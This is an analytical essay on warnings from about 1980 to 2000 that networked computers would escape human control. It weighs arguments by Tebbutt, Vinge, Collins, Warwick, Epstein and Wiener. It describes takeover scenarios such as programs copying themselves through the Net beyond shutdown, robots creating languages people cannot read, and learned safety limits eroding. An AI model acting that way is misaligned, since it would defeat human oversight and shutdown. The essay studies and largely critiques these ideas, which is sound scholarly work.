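# Early warnings that communicating machines would escape human control

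## Who warned about machines talking to each other, and when?

Between about 1980 and 2000, a small number of journalists, novelists and scientists, most of them in Britain or the United States, predicted that communicating machines would escape human control. They disagreed about how and how soon this would happen, and two of them mostly welcomed it. Communicating machines are computers or robots that pass data or instructions to one another without a person relaying each message.

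*Mere Human Playthings* (Tebbutt, 1983), a June 1983 column in the British computer trade paper MicroScope, gives the simplest version of the idea. Computers could already make and answer telephone calls by themselves, it pointed out, so the international telephone system and all the computers on it "could form a single vast distributed computer", in which many machines in different places share the work. David Tebbutt imagined the computers of rival countries fighting a war electronically and issuing instructions to people as they went. If a machine reported that a third world war would start unless somebody assassinated a certain person, he asked, who would dare to ignore it? Tebbutt thought machines would probably take over the decisions that matter, and he wrote that he had no solutions to offer.

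People had worried about clever machines for much longer than this. Burck (1964) discussed the worry in *Will the computer outwit man?*, published in Fortune magazine. The worry also outlasted the period. *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, a Los Angeles Times response in March 1999 to three new books on superhuman machines, begins with HAL, the thinking computer of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is a single machine on one spaceship, and the story depends on how clever it is.

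Warnings about communicating machines attribute part of the danger to the links between them. The links may join many ordinary computers into one large system that nobody designed, as Tebbutt thought, or they may let a single clever program copy itself to other machines, out of people's reach. A rough way to tell this warning from the older one is to remove the links and see how much of the argument remains. Tebbutt's argument depends only partly on the links, because he also expected computers to write better programs than people could, which a computer with no telephone line could in principle do.

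### What networks could do

A network is a set of computers connected so that each can send messages to others. In 1983 the connection was usually a telephone line. A modem turned a computer's data into tones, which travelled down an ordinary line to a second modem that turned them back into data. Such connections already had many uses. *Micro Man* (Pask and Curran, 1982) covers electronic mail, the electronic transfer of funds, an information system for the Stock Exchange, and Prestel, British Telecom's service for calling up pages of text on a screen.

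In 1983 the open internet was still about five years away in Europe. CWI's *There's no I in AI* (2024) dates the continent's first open internet node to November 1988, at CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam. The node ran at 64 kilobits a second, so a megabyte, about the text of a long novel, took roughly two minutes to arrive. Tebbutt was therefore extrapolating a long way from machines that mostly dialled each other, exchanged some data and disconnected.

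By the mid-1990s, writers had much more to extrapolate from. The Marxist journal International Socialism counted about 200 million computers in the world in 1994, about 82 million of them in the United States, though many of these were not connected to anything. The first World Wide Web conference took place that year. National newspapers still had to explain the basics. In *Could we be on the super-hypeway to nowhere?*, Spillius (1994) set out to tell readers of The Independent how the Net worked.

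Much of what passed over the network was people writing to each other. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge supposed that the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity without the help their administrators gave one another on USENET, a worldwide collection of discussion groups. He saw the network as already a partnership of people and machines, and he counted the people as part of whatever might one day "wake up".

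### What artificial intelligence could do

Programs at the time were good at a few narrow tasks, most famously chess. Vinge wrote in 1993 that they played chess better than almost all humans. In a 1994 letter to The Spectator, Robert Cahn joked that nobody could blame Garry Kasparov, the world champion, for analysing more slowly than a Pentium processor.

Industry had more use for expert systems, programs that store the rules a specialist follows and apply them to individual cases. An early use was medical diagnosis, which Pask and Curran included in their survey. Dr Mowforth, a specialist, told The Spectator (1988) that programs could also extract such rules from examples, and that such learning machines were well established in major industries.

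Neural networks were less familiar. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which it adjusts in response to examples instead of following written rules. Small ones ran easily on a desktop computer by 1995, according to *Life on the Screen*, a book by Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They attracted interest partly because of emergence, which is behaviour of a whole system that is hard to predict from its parts studied separately. In another passage, Turkle wrote that emergent machine intelligence would for the foreseeable future exist "in only the most limited form". Elon University keeps both passages in its database of predictions from the early internet years.

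Her view was common by then, but the tone had been very different a decade earlier. A contributor to Creative Computing (1984) announced that electronics was replacing the human mind as steam had replaced muscle, and pointed to ICOT, Japan's national programme for a new generation of computers. After the disappointments that followed, the computer scientist Derek Partridge, who had spent 25 years in the field, wrote to The Spectator to calm its readers' fears. In *Switching off*, Partridge (1994) summed up the history of artificial intelligence as "one of failed predictions and scaled-down goals and objectives". Vinge knew of this problem, and passed on a remark by the writer Charles Platt that enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. To avoid being accused of forever pushing the date back, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before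 2005 or after 2030.

Nobody knew how much more computing power machines would need to match the human brain. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation where participants generally agreed that a machine could have a mind but disagreed about how much computing power the brain has. Most accepted that hardware would match it in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed, in which case those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

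This record of failure probably made the network idea more attractive. Thirty years of effort had not produced a mind by design, but a network might produce one without anybody designing it. Vinge came close to making this point. He wrote that networks and interfaces seemed "more mundane" than artificial intelligence, but that the internet was advancing faster than any other project he listed and might produce a mind first.

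### Forerunners

People had long feared that machines would escape human control, but most of the early warnings did not involve machines communicating with each other. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints a letter that Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, sent to a New Zealand newspaper that year. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, evolving far faster than animals, and predicted that people would become to them what the horse and the dog are to people. He thought the machines would be kind masters, since they would need people to breed and repair them, but he still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

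A century later the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He had discussed the subject in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), and in a 1965 paper, which Vinge quotes, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument does not depend on machines being networked. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000.

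Communication between machines enters this history with D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966). The United States hands control of its nuclear arsenal to a computer, Colossus, which soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar one, Guardian. Each machine asks for a line to the other, and the two governments agree. The computers begin with mathematics and are soon exchanging theories too fast for anyone to monitor. Alarmed, the leaders cut the line. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to shoot down the incoming one until the connection is restored. The leaders give in, and the two machines go on to extend their control over human life. Jones's plot depends on the link because, once the two computers act together, people no longer command a rival arsenal. The book became a film in 1970, so by Tebbutt's time filmgoers could already have seen a story about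 two computers joining forces.

### The writers

Two of the writers, Warwick Collins and Kevin Warwick, are easy to confuse. Collins (1948–2013) was a biologist who became a novelist. He was born in South Africa and lived in Britain from 1959. Warwick was professor of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, at the University of Reading. He was the more visible of the two, not least because he had a small sensor surgically placed in his arm. Smith (2001) mentions hearing him discuss the operation on the radio in *Alas, mankind, we knew him …*.

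Collins had written mainly thrillers set at sea, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Collins, Warwick*, before No Exit Press published his novel *Computer One* in 1993. Taylor (1998), in *The ghost in the machine*, says he wrote it in 1991 and no major publisher would accept it. In the novel, a vast network of computers runs the planet, people have too much leisure, and an elderly expert on insects works out that the system has decided to exterminate humanity. Collins then argued that the danger was real in an article in The Spectator of 8 October 1994. Its title was "Not with a bang but a bleep", as Collins (1994) confirms in *Digit dig*, a letter defending it. The preface to the novel's 1998 edition, "The End of Evolution", is very likely the same article under a new name, since Taylor traces it to The Spectator in 1994. Some years after the article, Collins argued in Prospect's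 *Lock up your laptops* that computers with full access to one another's information make up a single organism.

In *Machines 'could take over planet'*, Connor (1995) reported that Kevin Warwick had told the British Association that intelligent machines could begin to take over by the end of the 21st century, but the report does not discuss networks. Warwick was discussing them by March 1997, when he was promoting his book *March of the Machines*. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) wrote that machine intelligence can be distributed and that a network can spread decisions over a wide area. He then asked what would happen if such a network had missiles.

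Robert Epstein, the psychologist who founded the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, spoke to Charles Platt for a 1995 article in Wired. He expected an artificial intelligence to copy itself through the Net until there was no way to turn the copies off. He also pictured all such programs in nearly constant contact, so that anyone dealing with one of them would be dealing with "a world mind". Elon University has preserved these remarks, along with his complaint that every novel he had seen about artificial intelligence had missed the Net. The novel *Computer One* had come out two years earlier, but from a small British press he had no particular reason to know.

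Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the American computer maker Sun Microsystems, is a marginal member of this group because he worried more about machines copying themselves than about machines communicating. In a 2000 essay for Wired, he warned that humanity might face "something like extinction" within two generations, as the New Statesman reported. *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*, a hostile commentary, highlights his expectation of human-level computing power in about thirty years and his fear of tiny machines that reproduce themselves.

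| Date | Writer | Profession | Where published | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Gordon Pask and Susan Curran (Pask and Curran) | Professor of cybernetics at Brunel University; consultant and writer on new technology | *Micro Man*, a book | Computers are becoming a species in their own right, and the two species can co-operate | Hope, with imagined scenes |
| 1983 | David Tebbutt | Computer journalist | MicroScope | The telephone system and its computers could form one machine, and people will become its tools | Forecast |
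| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | Mathematician and novelist, San Diego State University | Paper for a NASA symposium; *Whole Earth Review* | Superhuman intelligence will come within thirty years, possibly from a network and its users | Forecast |
| 1993 to the later 1990s | Warwick Collins | Biologist and novelist | *Computer One*; The Spectator; Prospect | Linked computers form one organism that will compete with people | Fiction, then forecast |
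| 1995 | Robert Epstein (Elon University) | Psychologist | Interview in Wired | Artificial intelligences will multiply through the Net beyond recall | Forecast, partly hopeful |
| From 1995 | Kevin Warwick | Professor of cybernetics, University of Reading | British Association; Times Higher Education; *March of the Machines* | Machines will outthink people, who will lose control of an intelligent internet | Forecast |
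| 2000 | Bill Joy (New Statesman) | Co-founder and chief scientist, Sun Microsystems | Essay in Wired | Technologies that reproduce themselves could bring about human extinction | Warning of a risk |

The table gives the dates of the best-known statements, and Vinge's could go back further. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece for Omni magazine as his first "in-print fling" at the idea of a singularity, the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable. That was five months before Tebbutt's column.

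*Micro Man* is the hardest of these works to classify. Its most alarming line, that the information environment "builds itself and designs itself", comes from a chapter that Pask and Curran wrote as if from the year 2000, when Pask has become something between a consultant and a servant to the system, so it shouldn't be quoted as their description of 1982. But in the introduction they wrote in their own voice that a medium for computation was "evolving by itself", and they called their scenes of the further future forecasts. They admitted that machines might come to work against human interests, but they believed people could avoid this and hoped for a partnership in which each species enriched the other.

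Epstein, too, was ambivalent. He said he had no idea what the spread of artificial intelligence through the Net meant for the human species, but he just knew it had to happen. He also told Platt, in a remark that Elon University records, that people would gain a lot from such an intelligence and might start learning to live with it.

The forecasters also differed in how testable their predictions were. Vinge gave a window of 2005 to 2030. Kevin Warwick told the British Association to expect a computer with some human thinking abilities within fifty years, or by 2045. In Prospect, Collins allowed forty years for computers to take over the factories that make computers, and at most two or three decades of reasonable safety. Tebbutt and Epstein named no year, so their timing can't be tested.

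## Why would linking computers create something nobody had designed?

Tebbutt, Collins and Vinge all believed that a large enough network could amount to more than the machines in it. None of them wrote the reasoning out as a formal argument, but it has four steps, and Collins came closest to making all of them:

1. Computers exchange data faster than people can follow.
2. Computers with full access to one another's data make up a single system.
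3. A system of that size behaves in ways that nobody could predict by studying its parts.
4. So nobody designed the system as a whole, and nobody oversees it.

Any of these steps could be true and the next one false, so each needs its own test.

### Speed

Tebbutt started from the speed of signals in the human brain, which he put at 120 metres a second and called pretty slow compared with the inside of a computer. He was right about raw speed, since electrical signals in a cable travel at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, more than a million times faster.

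The comparison works less well for a network than for a single computer, because a network is much larger than a brain. At Tebbutt's figure of 120 metres a second, a signal crosses 15 centimetres of brain in little more than a thousandth of a second. A signal from London to Sydney, about 17,000 kilometres away, takes at least 85 thousandths of a second, nearly seventy times as long. Many brain fibres are slower than Tebbutt's figure, but even at a tenth of that speed, a signal would cross the brain in far less time than it takes to reach Sydney. If the telephone system and its computers had become one machine, signals between its distant parts would have taken a long time by computer standards.

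The quantity of data matters too. Many modems in 1983 carried 300 bits a second, or about thirty characters. That is only a little faster than most adults read, so someone watching a screen could almost have kept up with the messages between Tebbutt's computers. In 1988, the line to Europe's first open internet node carried about two hundred times as much, well over a thousand words a second, which was too fast for anyone to follow live. So the first step was barely true when Tebbutt wrote his column, but had clearly become true five years later.

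People can still supervise computers that communicate too fast to follow, by recording the exchange and reading it afterwards or by writing a program that watches for trouble. Speed prevents supervision only when the harm happens before anyone has looked, as Collins believed it did in the stock market crash of 1987. Tebbutt had a reason to expect such cases. He thought people were handing decisions to computers because life was becoming too complex for human brains to cope with in time, and anyone who checks every step loses the time the computer saved.

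Vinge took the idea of speed much further by asking readers to imagine a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors, so that a year of thinking for him takes about half a minute for them. Yet he called this advantage "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand dog years, would reach any human insight. The same doubt applies to networks, because many fast links between simple programs do not necessarily produce an intelligent one.

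### From many computers to one

Tebbutt argued by analogy for treating the telephone system and its computers as one machine. The human mind, he wrote, is already a whole bunch of parallel processors, with copies of its memory all over the place. He saw no reason why computers shouldn't work this way too, since the telephone could connect them. But engineers who build a distributed computer also write a program that divides the work among the machines. The telephone system had no such program, and Tebbutt did not explain what would make all its computers work on one problem instead of thousands of separate ones.

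Collins gave an actual principle in the essay *Lock up your laptops*. Prospect's online copy has no byline or date, but he almost certainly wrote it. The essayist mentions his own earlier article in The Spectator and critics who replied that people could simply switch the system off. Robert Cahn made that reply to Collins in The Spectator of 15 October 1994. The issue of Prospect is less certain, but the essay places the Spectator article "a few years ago", which suggests the later 1990s.

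Collins argued in Prospect that when one computer can access all the information in another in real time, the two are no longer communicating but "generating a single unified organism", however far apart they are. Real time here means quickly enough that one computer can use the other's data as if it were its own. Collins thought this development mattered more than neural networks in putting computers beyond absolute control. People were connecting computers to the internet apparently at random, without an overall plan, and he expected the result to be a single organism of unprecedented complexity and intelligence.

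The human brain lends some support to this principle. Its two halves work as one mind partly because a thick bundle of nerve fibres joins them. After surgeons cut that bundle to treat severe epilepsy, one half can sometimes respond to things the other has not registered. Vinge had a similar idea but treated it as a matter of degree. He expected future minds to communicate at many different bandwidths (the amount of data a link can carry each second), some far higher than those of speech or writing. Such minds might copy and merge parts of themselves. He suggested that a future ethics might distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. On that view, people today count as separate minds largely because the links between them carry so little data.

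But Collins's condition is very demanding, and the internet of the 1990s came nowhere near meeting it. A computer that requested a Web page received only that page. Passwords and incompatible programs kept most data from moving between machines. Even full access probably wouldn't have been enough. Two chess programs running on the same computer, each able to read everything the other had stored, would still play against each other, and each would use what it read to try to win.

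Vinge counted the network's users as part of what might "wake up", a phrase he put in quotation marks and did not define. He wrote of a single superhumanly intelligent entity, but in another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, the networks and their users wake up as plural "entities". That may only be a change of style, but a single mind would pose very different problems from a population of separate minds, and Collins's argument is about a single mind.

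Vinge expected the event to surprise even the researchers responsible for it. He wrote that if networking had by then spread into the small computers inside everyday products, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". The "as if" is important because one clever program that gained control of many connected devices would look much the same from outside as a network that had become a mind.

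Vinge thought a network might get there first because connections, bandwidth, stored data and computer speed were all increasing together, and the network already had millions of intelligent agents in its users. He compared the result to the biologist Lynn Margulis's vision of all life on Earth as a data processor, only running a million times faster. The lack of any central plan alarmed Collins, but Vinge saw it as a sign of the network's potential. His version is easier to believe because the users supply intelligence and purposes, so the machines don't have to produce either. That dependence on users also makes it a weaker warning about escape, since a network that can't think without its users has not escaped them. Vinge admitted, though, that even an internet that woke up along with all mankind could look like a nightmare.

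### Three computers and a shortage of bread

Calling computers "linked" can mean that they are connected, exchange data, share a goal or act as one. Each of these requires more than the one before, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a shop, a warehouse and a delivery firm each own a computer. The shop needs 100 loaves on its shelves tomorrow morning and has 70.

The owners connect the three computers by modem, so that any one can call the other two. None of the programs contains an instruction to call another computer, so nothing happens, and the shop opens with 70 loaves.

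Next the owners agree on a format, so that when the shop's computer sends the number 70, the other two treat it as loaves in stock, not loaves sold. They also give each computer full access to the others' data. The shop's program orders 30 loaves and the warehouse's program releases them. But to save fuel, the delivery firm's program sends out a lorry only when there are at least 50 loaves to carry. The lorry doesn't leave, and the shop again opens with 70 loaves, even though all three computers have complete information about the shortage.

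The owners then rewrite the programs to give all three computers the same goal of having 100 loaves on the shelves by morning, however much fuel that takes. Each computer detects that 30 loaves are missing and orders 30 from the bakery. Ninety loaves arrive, and the shop opens with 160.

Finally the owners add a rule that only the warehouse's computer may order bread, and that the other two must wait for its decision. The three machines now act as one for the first time, so thirty loaves arrive and the shop opens with 100.

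At each stage the owners had to add something the wiring did not provide: a format, a common goal, or a rule about who acts. Collins required only that machines have full access to one another's data to count as a single organism, but with that access alone they still worked at cross purposes.

None of the owners planned the morning with 160 loaves, and nobody could have predicted it by reading any one of the programs alone. It is a small case of emergence, as step 3 describes, and it happened because the machines failed to act as one. So when a network surprises the people who run it, the surprise is poor evidence that the network has become a single organism, and may even be evidence that it hasn't.

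Vinge seems to have understood that connecting people does not organise them. He suggested research on using local networks to make human teams that were more effective than their members. He proposed regarding such a team as a "combination organism", but thought somebody would have to invent something like the rules of order used in meetings for it.

Epstein's picture of a program that copies itself through the Net offers the most plausible way for a network to acquire a common goal and a rule for acting together without anybody adding them, though he did not present it as an answer to this objection. The copies would start with the same formats and the same goal, which would remove much of the difficulty, but they would still need a way to divide up the work so that they didn't all order bread at once. The danger would then come mostly from the program, which somebody must have written,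 either directly or through another program, and the network would only have helped it spread.

### Things that nobody designed

Collins accepted in Prospect that human designers might configure the individual computers, but he denied that any one human mind had designed the whole. He concluded that the vast systems of connected computers "will have emerged independent of human control".

Collins was right that nobody had designed the network as a whole. But nobody designed the English language, London or the world economy either, and people still regulate, repair and alter parts of all of them, with mixed success. Collins needed a further premise to get from "nobody designed it" to "nobody controls it", and he didn't supply one. Vinge's description of system administrators helping one another on USENET suggests otherwise. In 1993 a great many people were overseeing the network, although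 nobody was in charge of them.

Tebbutt had a better reason for worry, which applies even when a technology has designers. He compared the computer industry to the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, where some scientists worked night and day on filtering uranium out of a corrosive gas and others on the best way of throwing two lumps of it together. Tebbutt wrote that individual participants forgot the terrible consequences or could not foresee them. He argued that skilled people can each solve the problem in front of them and give little thought to what they are making together, and he believed that hardly anyone in computing was aware of the threat they were creating.

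Vinge gave a milder version of step 4 in a 1995 Wired interview, which Elon University has preserved. He said technology still needs "some human medium to express itself", but human intervention had become "a weaker and weaker constraint" on it. This version of the step is the easiest to defend. It requires only a gradual loss of human influence, which could happen even if no network ever became an organism or woke up.

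### Partridge's vacuum cleaners

Partridge published the best-known joke mocking the single-organism argument a week after Collins's article in The Spectator. He told readers that Collins's fears were groundless and that the real menace was vacuum cleaners, which are motivated solely to clean and are all "thoughtlessly interconnected through the National Grid", the network that carries Britain's electricity. Further progress, he wrote, might produce a national or even global consciousness that wanted to rid the world of dust, dirt and crumbs. He was particularly suspicious of automatic dishwashers. He quoted Collins's plea for a responsible discussion and offered to start one by proposing that all new vacuum cleaners run on batteries, especially any with the free will to control their suction power, and that households avoid running too many cleaning appliances on one circuit.

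The letter is a good refutation of the idea that connecting machines is enough to form a mind. It also addresses a slightly stronger idea, because Partridge's machines share a goal as well as a grid, and the notion that they might form a mind is still absurd. The letter also mocks words like "motivated" and "free will", which easily make an ordinary machine sound like a conspirator.

But vacuum cleaners exchange no information. When thousands of people switch them on at once, the extra load slightly slows the alternation of the current across the whole grid, so in a sense each machine affects all the others. But no vacuum cleaner measures the change or responds to it. The argument in Prospect is about computers that can read everything in one another's memories, so the joke does not apply to it. (Partridge was answering the Spectator article, where Collins may have put the point less precisely.)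 A reply to the stronger version has to explain why machines that do exchange information might still fail to act together, as in the case of the bread.

Collins didn't point out the difference. In his letter of 22 October, he called the point about vacuum cleaners a typical response from a computer scientist to detailed arguments, and judged it "above average from that fraternity". The exchange ended without either man discussing what the links between computers carry.

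### Languages that people could not read

In a 1999 interview for Salon's *Professor cyborg*, Kevin Warwick claimed that machines would come to talk in ways people could not understand. If so, recording their exchanges to read later would be no use. He said intelligent robots could do things nobody had imagined, and could "communicate with each other and create their own languages". He had just described how one of his robots at Reading trained another over the internet. He regarded that as a fairly simple demonstration that robots learn and adapt, and the interview contains no example of a language robots had invented.

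The prediction is not far-fetched. Machines had long exchanged signals that people could not read unaided, such as the tones anyone could hear by picking up a telephone during a modem call. Engineers had written the rules for those tones, but Warwick was talking about signals that no engineer had chosen.

Such signals might arise between two robots moving about in a pen, where only the one in front can detect walls. The front robot can sound any of four tones, and at first it picks one at random. Whenever the robot behind happens to turn in time to avoid a wall, both programs strengthen the settings they just used. After many trials, the third tone has come to mean "wall ahead", although nobody decided that it should. A person who had only a recording of the tones could not tell what they meant.

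A person who could also watch the robots would do much better, by noting what each of them did after each tone. Karl von Frisch worked out the meaning of the honeybee's dance in much this way. Engineers can also inspect a robot's memory and run it through the same morning twice, which he could not do with a bee. So a private language would remain private only until somebody deciphered it. That could take considerable work if the signals were numerous and kept changing, and people might well fall behind. But the robots would have arrived at their signals because these helped with the task that people had set, not in order to hide anything.

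Pask and Curran had already given a more general reason to expect machines that people can't follow, which applies even if the machines don't communicate. Adding 8,623 to 164,298 on a Japanese abacus takes eight visible actions. On the calculating machine Blaise Pascal invented in 1642, the same sum takes three, because the wheels inside do the carrying. The user of a modern computer supervises none of the steps, and even its designers may not know exactly what it is doing at a given moment. Pask and Curran summed up the history of computing as one of "increasing delegation of control and increasing machine inscrutability".

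They also wrote that every increase in automation had required a corresponding increase in communication between people and machines, since people have to tell the machine what to do and understand what comes out. This works against Warwick's prediction. Nobody minds that the wheels in Pascal's calculator hide the carrying, because anyone can check the total. A group of robots whose exchanges nobody could read might be acceptable if people could check the results, but would become a problem in tasks where they could not.

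### Two species that might co-operate

Pask and Curran agreed with Collins that computers had become an evolving species. As evidence, they wrote in 1982 that computers could design other computers, and machinery controlled by microprocessors could build them, "with little or no human intervention". Cahn denied this in The Spectator in 1994, writing that a computer could not copy a circuit mask, cut metal or mould plastic, and that "Man does all that". Machines did many of the jobs he listed by then, but he was closer to the truth about the process as a whole, because people built, supplied and ran the factories.

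Pask and Curran's expectations of the new species were the opposite of Collins's. They thought of evolution here as a process in which people and their tools change each other. People make a tool, using it changes their ideas, and they alter the tool to suit the new ideas. In their view, computers were therefore neither independent of people nor subservient to them. Co-operation might eventually produce a new pair of species that depended on each other. They even considered speaking of a single species, "mind", which might live in one person or many, in machines, or in things nobody had yet imagined.

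Pask and Curran complained that the computers of 1982 attended to one thing after another, whereas a person with a new idea has to hold several thoughts in mind at once. They believed that better designs, including networks of computers, could overcome this limit, and that only then could computers and human thinkers form a really productive partnership. They looked forward to much the same development that Tebbutt dreaded, in which many processors would work in parallel, as in a brain.

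The weakness in Pask and Curran's optimism is that it depends on people staying involved in design. A tool comes to reflect its users' ideas because the users keep deciding what to change about it. But Pask and Curran also claimed that computers can already design and build computers with hardly any human help. If so, the process that was supposed to keep the two species in step is disappearing.

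Collins reasoned from cases in which one species drives out another. Vinge cited Margulis's arguments that mutualism, in which different organisms benefit each other, is the great driving force in evolution. Both happen in nature, so even a reader who agrees to call computers a species has no reason yet to expect one outcome over the other.

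## In what sense would the machines act on their own?

Whether computers compete with people or co-operate with them, calling them a species implies that they act on their own. This property is autonomy, and the warnings run together at least four senses of it:

- The machine works without an attendant, as an automatic lift does.
- It learns, so that it behaves in ways nobody wrote into its program.
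- It maintains itself and makes copies of itself.
- It has goals of its own, which nobody gave it.

A machine can be autonomous in one of these senses and not in the others. A lift works unattended but doesn't learn. A computer virus copies itself from disk to disk, but its author decided what it does there. A program that learns to play draughts still has only the goal its programmer chose, which is to win. A goal here is an outcome that a machine keeps working towards, changing its actions when something gets in the way. A missile that follows a turning aircraft has a goal in this sense, though people chose that goal for it.

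Writers can easily slip from one sense of acting on their own to another. In a synopsis of Kevin Warwick's *March of the Machines* reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, the publisher credits him with robots that teach each other lessons and "behave as they wish with regard to human beings". The robots would need to have wishes to behave this way, whereas they could teach each other if they were only able to learn.

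| Writer | Works unattended | Learns | Maintains or copies itself | Has goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tebbutt | Yes, and his main argument needs little else | Not needed | Computers write better programs | Only in his talk of "power games" |
| Vinge | Taken for granted | Not needed | Machines design better machines | Implied when he compares a machine to a prisoner |
| Collins in Prospect | Computers run factories | Neural networks revise what they have learned | Computers make computers and supply their own energy | Not needed, because an instruction to self-repair would have a similar effect |
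| Epstein | Programs spread through the Net | Not needed | His main idea | Left open |
| Kevin Warwick | Missiles launch with no human action | Robots go beyond their programming | Robots rebuild themselves | Self-preservation, which people build in or which evolves |
| Joy | Taken for granted | Not needed | His main idea | Not needed |

### Asimov's first law

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law forbade the robots in his stories to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Collins conceded in Prospect that such a rule might have worked at an earlier stage of computing. He thought it could no longer work, partly because experience constantly changes what a neural network has learned. An instruction not to attack people could be changed in the same way, so nobody could expect it to be absolute.

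A hypothetical robot arm shows how this might happen. Its program adds two weights and moves the arm if the total is above zero. A box waiting for collection counts +3 and a person standing close counts −5, so when both are present the total is −2 and the arm stays still. But the program also learns from delays, moving the weight for a person half a point towards zero every time a box leaves late. After five late boxes that weight is −2.5 and the total is +0.5, so the arm moves while somebody is standing next to it, even though nobody programmed it to ignore people.

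The builders could have prevented this by training the network and then fixing its weights before putting it to work, as engineers in the 1990s commonly did. Or they could have let it keep learning and placed a light beam in front of the arm, set to cut the motor's current whenever somebody crossed the beam. Learning would not change the beam, which is not part of the network. Collins himself described a similar case. By his account of the 1987 stock market crash, linked computers kept selling until people shut down the markets, which did not require the computers to accept an instruction to stop.

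A limit of this kind has to be simple enough for a device to enforce. The beam only has to detect a body, but enforcing Asimov's law would mean detecting harm. If a network recommends which patients to treat first, no sensor can tell a harmful recommendation from a harmless one. Checking the recommendations would take judgement, and if the builders used a second neural network for that, Collins's argument would apply to it too. So Collins was right that nobody could guarantee the first law as Asimov worded it, but it doesn't follow that every limit on a learning machine will wear away.

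Asimov's laws would probably never take effect in war. A. M. Andrew (1999) pointed out in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of a revised edition of Warwick's book, that people set the laws aside as soon as they enlist machines in their conflicts.

### Factories without people

A cut-off switch or a light beam works only while people control the machine's surroundings, including its power supply. Collins expected people to lose that control too. He wrote in Prospect that within forty years computers would control factories that make other computers, creating a "closed loop" of manufacture. The network would also be connected to the energy supply and would eventually be able to supply its own energy. Collins said a new species would then exist. He thought this would happen without any special technical breakthrough if artificial intelligence kept expanding at its present rate.

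A computer can control a factory in which hundreds of people work. To make more computers without people, machines would also have to mine the copper, purify the silicon, drive the lorries and mend the power lines. If making a computer takes a thousand different jobs and machines do 990 of them, people still have to do the other ten, however many computers there are.

Some of the gaps proved hard to close. Arthur Samuel, who wrote one of the first learning programs while at the American computer company IBM, later drafted comments on an early 1950s paper about the future of automatic machinery, in which he judged that the automatic factory was "still not fully realized" (Samuel, 1981). In another version of the comments, he explained that people had underestimated the difficulty of connecting computers to the physical world, and especially how much even the most menial factory task depends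 on sight. He still thought the automatic factory was coming. Collins wrote more than a decade later and allowed another forty years, so his date was not absurd, but his claim that no breakthrough was necessary looks weak.

But an open loop would not necessarily keep people in charge. The ten remaining jobs give people power over the machines only if the workers who do them could refuse together. Miners and electricians work for wages, and few ask whether a person or a program placed the order. So even if Cahn was right that computers could not make circuits, that would not have shown that people would stay in charge.

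A closed loop would remove the machines' need for people, and with it one reason to treat people well. It would not give the machines a motive, but they could do harm without one, just as bindweed can ruin a garden by maintaining and copying itself without any plans.

### Programs that surprise their programmers

Kevin Warwick expected robots to reprogram and rebuild themselves, and his evidence was that they could already learn. He told Salon it was "a complete load of rubbish" to think people can always determine what programmed machines will do. He said his own robots "aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do".

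Calling a robot "just programmed" can mean that somebody specified its every movement, or that somebody chose what the movements were for. Warwick was right to deny that his robots were programmed in the first sense, because they worked out for themselves how to move around a pen without hitting the walls. But people had decided that hitting the walls was a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that robots can learn behaviour nobody wrote, but not whether they could acquire a goal that people hadn't given them.

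Specialists had made the point about unpredictability long before. An article reprinted in Creative Computing (1977) called it wrong to suppose that a programmer can accurately predict what his program will do, because this ignores how complex the processing in a learning machine can be. The best-known dispute on the subject took place even earlier, in the journal Science in 1960, between Samuel and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics.

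In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a draughts program from IBM, where Samuel had written one. A simple draughts program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. A learning program also stops playing from time to time to review the record of earlier games and work out which weights best fit the wins. Wiener wrote that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that such machines escape their makers' "completely effective control".

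Wiener accepted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they make. His larger worry was that they may understand it only long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is no longer any use. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Similarly, people might have a working means of turning a machine off but not know until too late that they should use it. He therefore wanted them to be sure that the purpose they put into such a machine was the one they desired.

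Samuel replied in Science later that year that machines have no will of their own, and that the people who program them are the source of any intentions they seem to have. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and wrote that some problems ought, in all justice, to be delegated to machines. He was still critical in 1981, when he described Wiener's later concern with automation as "almost paranoid" and Wiener's fears as largely unjustified.

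Yet Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about whether machines have a will than this suggests. In a paper from the early 1950s, Wiener had written that the danger from machines was not "an independent will" but "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Commenting on the paper in 1981, Samuel quoted this passage and thought it still valid. If Wiener still believed it in 1960, Samuel's reply missed his main argument, because a machine with no will can still do damage before anyone understands what it is doing.

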